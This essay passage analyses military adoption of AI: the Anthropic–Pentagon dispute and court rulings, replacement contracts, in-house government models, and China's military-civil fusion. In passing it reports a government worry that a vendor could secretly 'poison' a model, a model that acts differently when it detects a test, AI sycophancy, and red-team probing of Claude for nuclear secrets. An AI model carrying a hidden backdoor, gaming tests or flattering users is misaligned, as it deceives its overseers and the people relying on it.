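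She also found that the Pentagon had skipped steps the law required. Hegseth had to determine that no less intrusive measures would work and explain to Congress which ones he had considered, but the six identical letters he sent to congressional committees discussed none of them. Under Pentagon regulations, the risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence. Instead it came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time, and it came one business day after Hegseth had announced the result.

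The government's account of the danger changed as the case went on. In mid-March Michael declared that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during an operation. A week later he dropped that claim and wrote instead about the risk in updates. By the summer, government lawyers argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version. Lin answered that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so Anthropic differed from other companies only in that the government didn't trust it.

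Lin concluded that this distrust came largely from Anthropic's public statements, which the First Amendment protects. Michael had written that the risk grew when the company behaved "in an increasingly hostile manner through the press". Government lawyers replied that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the clause without public comment. Lin was not persuaded, because Anthropic had worked under usage restrictions for two years without anyone raising a security concern, and the government was now claiming that the company might tamper with Claude whatever the contract said. If that were true, accepting the clause would not have removed the risk.

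She also ruled that the government had violated due process by punishing Anthropic before telling it why. By then the government had conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for his ban on all commercial dealings, and had stopped defending it. Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

Lin's ruling protected Anthropic from being branded an enemy and cut off from other customers, but it did not protect a developer's limits on military use. She described the Pentagon as free to choose its AI vendor, and she did not order it to use Claude or accept any restrictions. Hegseth could still demand "any lawful use" from every supplier and stop buying from those that declined.

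### The September ruling for the Pentagon

The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on September 25, partly because it applied a different law. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 lets agencies exclude suppliers of risky information technology, and legal challenges go straight to that court. The act's definition of risk, as set out in the court's opinion, includes the danger that "any person" may "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny, disrupt or manipulate its use, and it does not mention an adversary.

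Anthropic argued that "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage, so Congress must have had hostile acts in mind. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, disagreed. CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, gives a critical account of their reasoning in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The two judges took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow it. On their reading, neither word requires a bad motive, so Anthropic's good intentions didn't matter.

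On that reading, Claude's built-in restrictions had sometimes blocked government requests, and the dispute over the overseas operation had left the department unsure whether the model would perform when needed. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Rao called it "a fundamental black box".

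The majority also rejected the constitutional claims that had succeeded in California. It found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for its views on regulating AI. On due process, it held that the Pentagon had promptly given the company notice and reasons, then a fair chance to contest them. That chance came after the exclusion had taken effect. According to Anthropic's brief, the company received the full determination on March 19, sixteen days after Hegseth signed it. In June the Pentagon turned down the company's request to reconsider, MLex reported.

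Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on the meaning of the statute. She concluded from its wording and history that Congress had aimed it at "nefarious actors" who subvert systems by deception, which Anthropic had not done. She warned that under the majority's definition, a contractor is a risk if it is willing and able to enforce a restriction that the department thinks unreasonable.

The majority's concern was sensible, because a soldier whose software stops working is in the same trouble whether the supplier acted from malice or conscience. However, developers generally train their models to refuse some requests, so the definition would seem to fit most commercial models. The secretary must still find that an exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure would be enough, but the court gave his judgement on national security considerable deference. That leaves him a lot of room to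 choose which supplier to exclude.

That could discourage developers from being candid. A company that warns the Pentagon about its model's weaknesses, and insists on limits because of them, creates evidence that could help to exclude it, while a company that keeps quiet about an equally unreliable model does not. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies told the court that the government's actions would chill professional debate about the technology's risks. They have an interest in the outcome, but they are also among the people most likely to notice a dangerous fault first.

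The two rulings conflict mainly over why Hegseth acted. They conflict less over the meaning of "supply chain risk", because the statutes differ. Lin considered the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain together with Trump's order and the ban on commercial dealings, which made the exclusion look like punishment. The appeals court reviewed only the exclusion, which by itself looks more like a customer declining to buy. But both courts considered Hegseth's March 3 decision, and they can't both be right about his reasons for it. For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems under the 2018 act, although the September ruling did not restore the wider measures Lin struck down.

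In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's claim that the decision gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive. Morse expects the court to agree to a rehearing because, in three major cases since 2018, it has reversed panels that sided with the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and a rehearing wouldn't guarantee a different result.

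### The agreements that replaced Claude

OpenAI reportedly completed its own agreement for classified networks on February 27, the day of the Anthropic deadline. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later called the deal "definitely rushed". OpenAI published part of the agreement, which lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's system for all lawful purposes but does not let the system independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After criticism, the two sides added a ban on intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies.

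The surveillance wording covers the practice that had worried Amodei, so OpenAI obtained in writing something close to what the Pentagon had refused Anthropic. The weapons wording is weaker than Anthropic's red line because it applies only where another rule already requires human control, and the Pentagon writes many of those rules. If the department relaxed its policy on autonomous weapons, the contract's limit would probably relax too. OpenAI also relies on its own safety stack, which the contract lets it keep.

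The amended contract that Biddle obtained adds that OpenAI will place engineers with the military, including at the combatant commands that run operations. The engineers may notice problems that the company couldn't see from outside, though their job is to help the government use the system. The contract has a section called "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of it. The released documents for Google and xAI contain no such section, although the government had not yet handed over those companies' agreements for classified networks. Two drafts, which the government says it released by mistake, included a request that OpenAI minimise refusals.

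Google's agreement followed in April. The Information reported that it describes Gemini as not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operational decisions. Such wording expresses Google's wishes about how Gemini is used but gives the company little to enforce. xAI had accepted the "all lawful use" standard in February and has disclosed less about its terms than the other two companies.

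On May 1 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for what its press release called "lawful operational use" on classified networks. The choice of frontier models is narrower than that number suggests. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle are included largely as cloud providers. NVIDIA is best known for its chips, though it also publishes open-weight models, and Reflection is a young company that develops them. SpaceX is included because it had merged with xAI. That leaves OpenAI, Google and SpaceX as the main developers of closed frontier models, and all three had accepted some form of the lawful-use standard.

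Replacing Claude was slow even with these agreements in place. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* explains that staff had to detach it from each system separately, and that any successor needed its own security reviews before it could enter a classified network. In March, during the phase-out, U.S. Central Command was using Claude in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Biddle cites. The Pentagon was relying in a war on a product it had declared an unacceptable risk, which seems to weaken the case for the designation but supports the argument against depending on a single model.

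### The clause for civilian agencies

In March 2026 the General Services Administration proposed a similar rule for civilian agencies. Its draft clause would have required AI suppliers to license their systems for any lawful government purpose, and would have barred those systems from refusing requests because of the supplier's policies. Suppliers objected, and the agency extended the comment period and postponed the clause.

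The Pentagon's arguments don't apply very well to civilian agencies. A tax office or a benefits agency isn't fighting a battle that a supplier could interrupt, and it can usually wait a few days while lawyers settle what a contract means. Civilian agencies also hold far more information about ordinary Americans than most military units do, so a supplier's limit on surveillance would matter more there.

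## The case for models run by the state: in-house government laboratories

A government that doesn't want to depend on a supplier's consent can run models itself, in a laboratory that answers to ministers instead of shareholders. Supporters also value the laboratory's staff, who can test a model on secret material. But most systems that militaries describe as their own still contain a company's model.

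### Hosting, adapting and training

One way for a state to control a model is to install a company's weights on government machines. The state needs specialised chips, engineers to maintain them and a company willing to hand over the weights. It can then decide who uses the model, keep its prompts private and choose when to change versions. It usually doesn't learn what data the company used for training, and it may have no right to retrain the model.

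Some government bodies settle for less control. Sandia National Laboratories' *SandiaAI chat* describes how the lab, one of the three US nuclear weapons laboratories, set up a separate copy of ChatGPT in its own part of Microsoft's cloud, on machines that Microsoft still owned. Staff could ask it about sensitive but unclassified work.

A military can also fine-tune an open-weight model. A few engineers can do this with a modest number of chips, but they need good examples of military work and colleagues who know that work well enough to spot a wrong answer. The military then has full control of its copy, but the copy inherits any faults from the original training, some of which may be hard to find.

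Training a model from scratch gives the state control over everything, including the data and what the model refuses to do. It also takes thousands of chips, an enormous amount of text and researchers whom private companies pay extremely well. A leading developer can spend billions of dollars because customers across industries share the cost, while a defence ministry would have to pay alone.

### NIPRGPT and CamoGPT

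The US Air Force launched NIPRGPT in June 2024 and named it after NIPRNet, the Pentagon's unclassified network. In its launch statement, the Air Force Research Laboratory called it an "experimental bridge" for use while the service explored commercial products. The laboratory developed the platform but doesn't seem to have trained the models. A spokesperson described NIPRGPT as commercial tools that industry had integrated in coordination with the laboratory, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31*.

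The public rules for using NIPRGPT were unusually detailed. The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) told users not to enter classified, export-controlled, personal or health information. The system logged and audited every interaction, and users had to consent to monitoring. A certified Pentagon red team ran "extensive tests" on the infrastructure and the models.

Nearly all of this was about keeping data safe. The FAQ warned that the models could give false answers and made users responsible for checking them, but gave no error rates or red-team findings. It also classed details of the system's design and incident response as controlled information. 404 Media's *Air Force Documents on Gen AI Test Are Just Whole Pages of Redactions* reported that the laboratory released only blacked-out pages about a separate generative AI contract.

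More than 700,000 people used NIPRGPT during its development and pilot phase. The Air Force had planned to run it into 2026, but after GenAI.mil opened on December 9, 2025, the service decided to close NIPRGPT on December 31, when the current contract ended. Users had three weeks to move their work and no tool for exporting it. According to an internal memo, GenAI.mil might not meet every need. No public evidence suggests that NIPRGPT had failed a safety test. The Pentagon had adopted what the CDAO called a "commercial-first approach", and a single service's experiment was hard to justify alongside a product for the whole department.

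The Army made a different choice about CamoGPT, which its Artificial Intelligence Integration Center began prototyping in 2024. CamoGPT draws on internal doctrine and training materials and can handle some classified information. The U.S. Army's *Army Intelligence* describes a team of eight people, five of them contractors. A team that size can build a useful product around a language model but couldn't train a frontier model.

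In 2025 the Army opened a separate workspace that now offers more than 23 approved models from industry, and it returned CamoGPT to research and development. It kept CamoGPT after GenAI.mil arrived because it wanted somewhere to test agents before passing them to operational units, according to DefenseScoop's *Army’s CamoGPT won’t be phased out as Pentagon embraces more commercial genAI* (2026). This seems a good use for an in-house system, since a research team can let an agent fail without disrupting anyone's work. But the Army doesn't appear to have published results from these tests.

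CamoGPT's rules of use are also largely unknown. The Jackpot's *The US Army Is Using ‘CamoGPT’ to Purge DEI From Training Materials* describes the Army using it to remove content on diversity, equity and inclusion. There is no sign that anyone outside the government had a say in this. Commanders can change the permitted uses of an in-house system by giving a new order.

### OpenAI's model at Los Alamos

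In May 2025 an OpenAI representative arrived at Los Alamos with armed guards and locked metal briefcases. According to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, the briefcases held the weights of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, for installation on the Venado supercomputer. By August Venado was on a classified network, and scientists at Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia were sharing the model. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said the subjects they would study included plutonium ageing and protection against biological threats.

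Venado contains 2,560 of Nvidia's combined processor and graphics chips, so even running somebody else's model can take a lot of hardware. Unclassified research projects lost access to the machine when it moved to a classified network. That was one reason the laboratory planned two new supercomputers, one for weapons work and the other for less sensitive science.

OpenAI kept a role after delivery. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) promised "careful and selective review of use cases" in nuclear security, and advice on safety from OpenAI researchers with security clearances. It did not say whether those researchers could block a use. Neither party appears to have published tests of o3 on weapons work. The two have developed evaluations of how scientists can use AI safely in biology laboratories, according to OpenAI's *Advancing the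 next era of national science* (2026), but good results on those evaluations would reveal little about whether AI is safe to use in work on plutonium.

Those missing tests matter because scientists came to rely on the model so quickly. Gary Grider, who runs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that he was surprised how fast people "became dependent on it". Geoff Fairchild, a deputy director of the laboratory's National Security AI Office, said he had never discussed the odds of an AI catastrophe with colleagues. Weapons scientists are used to checking calculations whose errors could be disastrous, which should help them catch a bad answer. That experience may help less with a model that behaves differently when it detects a test, a problem that ordinary simulation software doesn't have.

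Hosting also brings a company's secrets closer to state secrets. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that hackers trying to steal a company's AI technology might enter systems close to nuclear work. The government could mistake the theft for reconnaissance of its nuclear weapons and retaliate more strongly than it otherwise would.

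### Unit 8200's Arabic model

*Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a joint investigation by +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian, reports that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, developed its own language model after first trying to use OpenAI's. An officer who presented himself as the leader of the unit's language-model project said OpenAI refused to give the unit direct access to its model or to let the unit install it on an offline system.

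The officer, Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff, said that existing models could process formal Arabic but not the spoken dialects the unit wanted to monitor. The internet contains few transcripts of everyday Arabic conversation, so the unit trained its model on conversations it had intercepted from Palestinians. One source put the training data at 100 billion words. Frontier developers train on trillions, but hardly anyone else could have gathered this collection.

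The unit also needed people who knew how to train a language model, and it got them after October 2023, when the war in Gaza brought in reservists who worked for Google, Meta, Microsoft and the Israeli company AI21 Labs. The investigation did not establish whether the unit trained its model from scratch or started from an open-weight model, but this is the clearest known case of a military training a large language model for itself.

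The model was still in training in the second half of 2024, and the reporters could not confirm whether the unit had put it to use. It was meant mainly to answer questions about particular people. No test results, error rates or rules of use are public, and there is no public sign of review by a body outside the army. When asked about the project, the army said only that it uses technology through "a rigorous process led by professionals".

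Better accuracy would not remove every danger. The unit's smaller language models already helped the army find Palestinians who expressed anger at the occupation. Intelligence sources told the reporters that the most pressing problem in the West Bank was the number of arrests these tools made possible, more than their mistakes. One source described a commander who wanted 100 arrests a month. A model that interpreted every call correctly would make such a quota easier to meet.

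OpenAI's refusal seems to have delayed Unit 8200 without stopping it. The army later bought access to OpenAI's technology through Microsoft's cloud. Even with its own model, the unit still relied partly on suppliers, and Microsoft later withdrew some of the cloud and AI services it used, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

### France's agency and Mistral

France both hosts models and adapts them. The French Ministry of the Armed Forces says its AI agency, AMIAD, signed a preliminary agreement with the French company Mistral in March 2025. A three-year framework deal followed that December, Army Recognition reports. It covers the armed forces and related bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission and the navy's hydrographic service.

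Mistral said its products would run on France's own infrastructure and that it would fine-tune models on defence data, according to The Star's *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement* (2026). France therefore controls the machines, while Mistral does at least some of the fine-tuning. Buying from a French company also protects the ministry against a foreign government cutting off its supply. But Mistral itself could still object to a use, and the terms that would govern such a dispute do not appear to be public.

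AMIAD has a clear line of political responsibility. Under an instruction from the French Ministry of the Armed Forces, its director reports to the minister through a committee that the minister chairs. The committee's permanent members include the chief of the defence staff and the head of arms procurement. But the agency has two jobs that may conflict. AASSDN, an association of French intelligence veterans, describes it as designing AI and deploying it on a large scale while watching over its robustness and safety. An agency that has promised generals a working system may be slow to report that the system isn't ready. No test results for the Mistral models appear to be public.

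### Has the Pentagon tried to build its own?

In March 2026, after the break with Anthropic, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it was bringing several language models into "government-owned environments" and that "engineering work has begun" (eWeek, *Pentagon Seeks Anthropic Alternatives Amid $200M Contract Dispute*). He probably meant installing existing models, since the Pentagon was looking at OpenAI's GPT and xAI's Grok at the time. By September the replacements were what Vincent's report called "military-tuned frontier AI models". There is no public evidence that the Pentagon trained a frontier model from scratch in 2026.

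The nuclear laboratories are more ambitious. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science* (2026), a fact sheet from August, proposes using weapons test data to build "frontier-class AI models for defense and research". It argues for sustained investment and doesn't show that such a model exists. CSIS notes that Congress has given the Department of Energy $150 million through 2026 to develop models with industry. The money could pay for useful specialised models, but it is far less than leading companies spend on computing.

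### The argument for state control

Supporters of in-house models want to remove the supplier's veto. A company can't switch off a copy on a machine that the state owns and keeps offline. But the district court found that Anthropic couldn't switch off Claude on the Pentagon's systems either, so state hosting adds less protection than it may seem to. A supplier can still decline to provide the next version, and a state needs to train its own models to avoid that risk completely.

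State laboratories can also test models in ways that a company can't alone. From April 2024, specialists at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the three weapons laboratories, tried to make Claude reveal dangerous nuclear information. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. An ordinary software engineer couldn't judge whether an answer would help somebody build a bomb, and the correct answer might be secret.

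The nuclear agency now leads part of the government's testing of frontier models for nuclear and radiological risk, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons*. This is a strong argument for having government experts test models, but such testing doesn't require the government to own them, since Anthropic owned Claude throughout.

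Freedom from commercial pressure is a more mixed advantage. A state laboratory has no investors waiting for a product launch, and it can hold back an unreliable model. It can also work on problems that companies ignore. Thom Mason, the director of Los Alamos, said in OpenAI's recorded discussion *Building the Future of AI* (2026) that there is fortunately "no commercial market for nuclear weapons", so his laboratory can't expect industry to develop all the tools it needs.

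However, governments have their own reasons to hurry. In the same discussion Kim Budil, the director of Livermore, said that staff responsible for weapons missions were more cautious than researchers because their mistakes had more serious consequences. Her laboratory had traditionally let them adopt new tools at a pace comfortable for them, but she no longer thought that would work and wanted to push them to move faster.

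### Rivals who check each other's work

The weapons laboratories offer the best example of how a state might check its own work. During the Cold War, Los Alamos and Livermore regularly competed to design nuclear warheads, and test explosions showed whether the designs worked. When the United States stopped those tests in 1992, the laboratories relied more on reviewing each other's calculations and experiments. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) called their peer review "healthy and robust". It described independent teams that work on the same problem with different methods as particularly valuable.

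Donald Haynes, who now leads the Los Alamos AI office, spent seven years on the red team that scrutinised Livermore's annual assessment of its weapons. He had the clearance and expertise to understand the work, and he had made his career at the rival laboratory. A military would struggle to find many people like that to check a chatbot on a classified network.

The system has weaknesses even for warheads. The National Academies found that, apart from certain major reviews, Los Alamos and Livermore had no written guidance on when to hold a review or what to do with its findings. They also urged Sandia to use more outside experts. In one warhead design study, officials saw the final designs before the competing teams could criticise each other's work, which reduced the study's value. Their handling of the study also left "deep resentments" at the laboratories.

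Applying the system to AI would be harder still. All three laboratories share the OpenAI model on Venado, so a fault in it could mislead a designer at Los Alamos and a reviewer at Livermore in the same way. The state would need to give reviewers a different model, or make them work without one, to get the independence that the National Academies valued. Weapons scientists can also compare their predictions with data from more than 1,000 past nuclear tests, but nobody has a comparable record for judging a language model's advice to a commander.

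### Falling behind the frontier

Government scientists admit that companies lead. Aric Hagberg, who heads computational sciences at Los Alamos, told Vox that "we find ourselves not in a leadership role here". In the June 2026 discussion, one of the two laboratory directors said their most important lesson was that they were not working at the necessary scale. Budil said classified laboratories buy "really smart machines" and then remove the parts that communicate, so staff can't get the data off them.

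Commercial models can now reach the military much faster. An official told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the Pentagon had recently integrated a version of Gemini within four days of its commercial release. At Los Alamos, about seven months passed between the agreement with OpenAI and the announcement that o3 was running on the classified network.

The delay improves safety only if the laboratory spends the time on tests, and an older model may make mistakes that a newer one would avoid. GenAI.mil is also already so popular that few staff might use a safer but noticeably weaker chatbot from a state laboratory.

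The lag behind the frontier matters less for narrow jobs. Unit 8200 needed a model that understood Palestinian dialects, and a frontier model's general ability was no substitute. Troops may also need models that run without a connection. Defense One (2026) argued that dependence on the cloud made frontier models unreliable for soldiers and unusable for future autonomous weapons, while OpenAI presented that dependence as a safeguard. A state laboratory that adapted a smaller open-weight model to run on a drone would solve the connection problem but also remove the safeguard.

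### One chain of command

The more serious objection to in-house models is that the people who build, test and use them may all answer to the same general or minister. A military tester may feel pressure to approve a system that a superior needs for an operation, much as a company's tester may feel pressure to approve a sale. The Federation of American Scientists raised this problem about a US executive order on frontier models with advanced cyber capabilities. The order lets the director of the National Security Agency both set the classified standard and decide which models meet it, with no outside validation.

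Supporters can reply that different organisations within a state can check each other. Los Alamos and Livermore have different managers and a long rivalry, and their staff gain respect by finding each other's errors. This is a good reply for nuclear weapons, although both laboratories answer to the same agency. It is much weaker for AMIAD and CamoGPT, because neither has a known rival with the access and authority to challenge its tests. It is weaker still for Unit 8200, which both intercepted the conversations and trained the model on them. An analyst there who doubted the model's answers might have to complain to the people who built it.

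## The case for joining civil and military development: China's military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is meant to let China avoid the lag that holds back state laboratories. Under this policy, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed wing of the Chinese Communist Party, should be able to use whatever companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba develop for the civilian market.

### From Deng's arms factories to Xi's strategy

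*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, a 2025 report by McFaul, Bresnick and Chou for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), traces the policy to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged state-owned arms makers to produce civilian goods as well. Hu Jintao introduced the policy under its present name in 2007. Xi Jinping then made it a central part of his defence programme and put more emphasis on what civilian companies can do for the army.

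In January 2017 the Party set up a commission, chaired by Xi, to direct the policy. Xi also chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology oversees the "Seven Sons of National Defence", a group of universities that do a great deal of military research. In July 2017 China's cabinet published an AI plan that asked companies, universities and arms makers to keep in regular contact, and encouraged strong civilian research teams to join defence projects.

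The policy influences companies mainly through rewards. Xi's government has tried, with mixed success, to lower the barriers that kept private firms out of defence contracts. A registered military supplier can get subsidies and a better reputation, and a company that does well on a small public contract may receive invitations to closed ones, which can pay better than civilian work. The state can also compel cooperation, since the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to assist state intelligence work.

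Chinese officials now use the phrase "military-civil fusion" less often in public. McFaul and colleagues couldn't establish why, but they found that the policy's goals hadn't changed. One plausible reason is that American officials had begun to cite the phrase when restricting trade with Chinese companies.

### Who wins the contracts

The best public evidence on suppliers comes from the PLA's own notices. McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts published between January 2023 and December 2024, and found 1,560 different winners. Of the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts, 243 (72%) were companies that didn't report any state ownership. Those companies won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions.

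State-owned companies received $242.9 million, about 63% of the disclosed contract value that went to the 338 organisations, and their contracts were on average more than four times as large as those of private companies. China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned maker of military electronics, won 90 contracts, while the most successful private company, iFlytek Digital, won 20.

In these figures, "AI-related" covers drones, virtual reality and logistics systems as well as language models. More than a quarter of the notices gave no contract value, and classified contracts don't appear. The private category depends on what companies report about themselves, which may reveal little. iFlytek Digital, for example, used to be a subsidiary of iFlytek, a voice-recognition company that played a key role in surveillance programmes in Xinjiang and Tibet. iFlytek reportedly sold its shares in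 2021, but the new owners were iFlytek executives.

An earlier CSET study covered nearly 350 AI equipment contracts from 2020. The two samples are too different to measure growth between them, but in the newer sample, the number of AI-related award notices the PLA published rose from 1,039 between May and December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024.

Civilian universities also compete for defence contracts. OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI* cites a press report that Shanghai Jiao Tong University, which is not one of the Seven Sons, signed 14 public defence contracts for AI-related systems in 2023 and 2024. One was for a maritime "kill web", a network that connects sensors with weapons at sea. The university also agreed to help the military track fast-moving targets and design underwater drones.

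### From a procurement notice to a working model

A PLA unit that wants a language model usually starts by posting a notice that describes the system and sometimes names the model. Companies then bid for the contract. Without involving or telling the developer, the winner, often an integrator, can download the weights, install them on the unit's own servers, and then connect the model to the unit's documents or fine-tune it.

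*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, 2026) gives several examples of Chinese military requests for systems using DeepSeek. In August 2025 a unit asked for a system to translate, extract information, draft documents and analyse flight paths. Other requests were for commanding groups of unmanned vehicles and for "psychological attack". In March 2025 a unit in Anhui Province wanted a cyber range, a network for practising cyberattacks and defence, compatible with DeepSeek and other large models.

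*China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (IANS, 2026) describes notices from a US congressional investigation. In October 2024, the Chinese military wanted models from Zhipu, a Beijing developer, for an office network. In January 2026, it wanted servers for a command system that could run both DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. A request in May 2026 named DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and models from MiniMax, and required them all to work on a military network without internet access. Chinese buyers, like the Pentagon, seem to want several interchangeable suppliers.

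Private companies have won most of the contracts for DeepSeek-based tools, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*. One of the largest contracts went to 100 Trust, a Shanxi company that builds its systems mainly on Huawei chips and has clearance for classified work. Its role is similar to Palantir's in the United States, except that Palantir normally needs a developer's agreement to use a closed model such as Claude.

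A notice shows that a unit wanted something, which is weaker evidence of adoption than delivery and much weaker than use in an operation. McFaul and Bresnick warn that their documents can't support broad claims about adoption. The congressional investigators identified no live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* judges only that the PLA has "likely" bought generative AI for intelligence work. The evidence is firmer in a few cases, including Norinco's vehicle and a design team at the Shenyang aircraft institute that was already using DeepSeek, according to its senior engineer.

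Foreign models also reach the PLA. The best-known case is the chatbot that PLA-linked researchers built on Meta's Llama. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 Nvidia H100 chips to run Qwen-32B and "DeepSeek-70B" in research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling. DeepSeek made its 70-billion-parameter reasoning model by training a version of Llama on the output of R1, so the laboratory probably wanted to run an adapted American model, although its request did not identify it as one.

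Other Chinese researchers have used distillation, which means training a small model on a larger one's answers, to copy what American models can do without having their weights. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents that found PLA-linked researchers used the technique widely. One military intelligence unit considered outside models unsuitable for classified information, so it had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarise software code and trained a domestic model on the summaries. The domestic model could then run inside military networks. But the code was sensitive, and the unit seems to have shown some of it to an American company's model.

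### The Chinese argument

Chinese military writers make a practical argument for speed. China has fewer advanced chips than the United States, and they credit DeepSeek with allowing the PLA to run capable models on weaker domestic processors. They also want models that keep working on a drone after an enemy has jammed its communications. One paper from the military's National University of Defense Technology put the energy saving in training at about 40% compared with "GPT-4-class systems". OpenAI has never published GPT-4's energy use, so the figure is a guess at best, but the general point about efficiency is sound.

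Fusion also has a strategic purpose. Its defenders see national power as a single stock of talent, factories and data, which a country facing a richer rival should not divide between military and civilian use. A civilian market pays for most of the research, and the military benefits. Some of the writers that Jamestown cites also value DeepSeek as a domestic technology that no foreign government can cut off.

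Chinese doctrine holds that the Party commands the armed forces, so the Party decides how the army uses its tools. A supplier has no accepted standing to overrule it on a military question, and the argument between the Pentagon and Anthropic over who sets the limits could hardly arise in the same form. American officials who object to "unelected tech executives" would recognise part of this reasoning, although Chinese voters did not choose the Party's leaders.

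Official writing gives human commanders a prominent place. On New Year's Eve 2024, PLA Daily, the newspaper of the Central Military Commission, argued that AI "must remain a tool guided by human judgment", as quoted in The Star's *China's military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield* (2025). Rong and Hu (2025), of the College of Joint Operations at the PLA's most senior academy, look further ahead in *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*, discussing how artificial general intelligence might change war.

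### What PLA writers say about testing

PLA writers are often frank about unreliable models. Some cited by Jamestown warned that DeepSeek's V3 sometimes gave unstable or dangerous tactical advice, such as overly aggressive target assignments. Defence research institutes reported that response times varied, that they struggled to reproduce results on a strained network, and that some tests used samples too small to support firm conclusions.

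Some of this writing is unreliable. It describes V3 as compact enough for small drones and R1 as too large, but DeepSeek built R1 on V3, which has 671 billion parameters, far too many to run on any small drone. The description may refer to one of DeepSeek's much smaller models, or a summary may have introduced the error. Either way, a commander should want to know exactly which version was tested.

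PLA Daily also discusses testing and data. For *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) searched about 57,000 of the newspaper's articles on AI, command or Party control and found about 340 that connected AI with the quality or handling of training data. They warned, for example, that a model trained on skewed data might direct fire at secondary targets, and that narrow training could produce high test scores but little real ability. Liu's *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield* reports that in June 2026 PLA Daily also warned of "AI sycophancy", the tendency of models to bend facts to suit their users.

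The institutions that test the technology may also want it to succeed. Groups affiliated with the National University of Defense Technology have published favourable benchmarks of DeepSeek and argued for its adoption. They also say that its benefits must be confirmed by military-grade verification and that humans must keep authority over it. These conditions are sensible, but no public evidence shows who can stop a deployment when a model fails, or whether anyone has done so.

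China's civilian AI rules probably don't cover military systems. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require security assessments for public-facing services that could influence opinion. They exempt organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public, which seems to exempt a chatbot on an internal army network. China's Data Security Law leaves rules for military data to the Central Military Commission. The commission may have strict rules of its own for testing models, but it hasn't published any.

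### DeepSeek's ban on military use

DeepSeek once had a stricter written rule on military use than OpenAI has today. Its October 2023 licence prohibited using its models "for military use in any way" (DeepSeek, 2023). Anyone who passed on a model, or a new model derived from it, had to include the same restriction, and DeepSeek repeated that condition in its guide to the licence.

The company first released V3 under these terms in December 2024. A month later, it released R1 under the MIT License, a standard open-source licence that gives users rights "without restriction". On March 24, 2025, it released an updated V3, also under the MIT License. TechNode's *DeepSeek upgrades V3 model with more parameters, open source shift* (2025) described the change as bringing the two models into line. SiliconANGLE (2025) noted that DeepSeek did not announce the update.

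No public document shows that military customers influenced DeepSeek's decision to drop the ban. The timing would fit an effort to help the PLA, since the requests for DeepSeek that CSET and Jamestown cite come from 2025. A more ordinary explanation is that the MIT License is popular with developers because it is short and familiar. Several Western companies also publish weights on terms that don't limit use.

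Like the limits in Meta's licence, the ban probably had little force once somebody had downloaded a model. DeepSeek's licence gave jurisdiction to courts in Hangzhou, where suing a PLA contractor would have been risky for a young Chinese company. The 2025 change still matters, because a contractor that builds DeepSeek into a weapon no longer breaks the developer's rules. The PLA can get broader terms from a public web page than the "any lawful use" terms the Pentagon had to negotiate with each American company.

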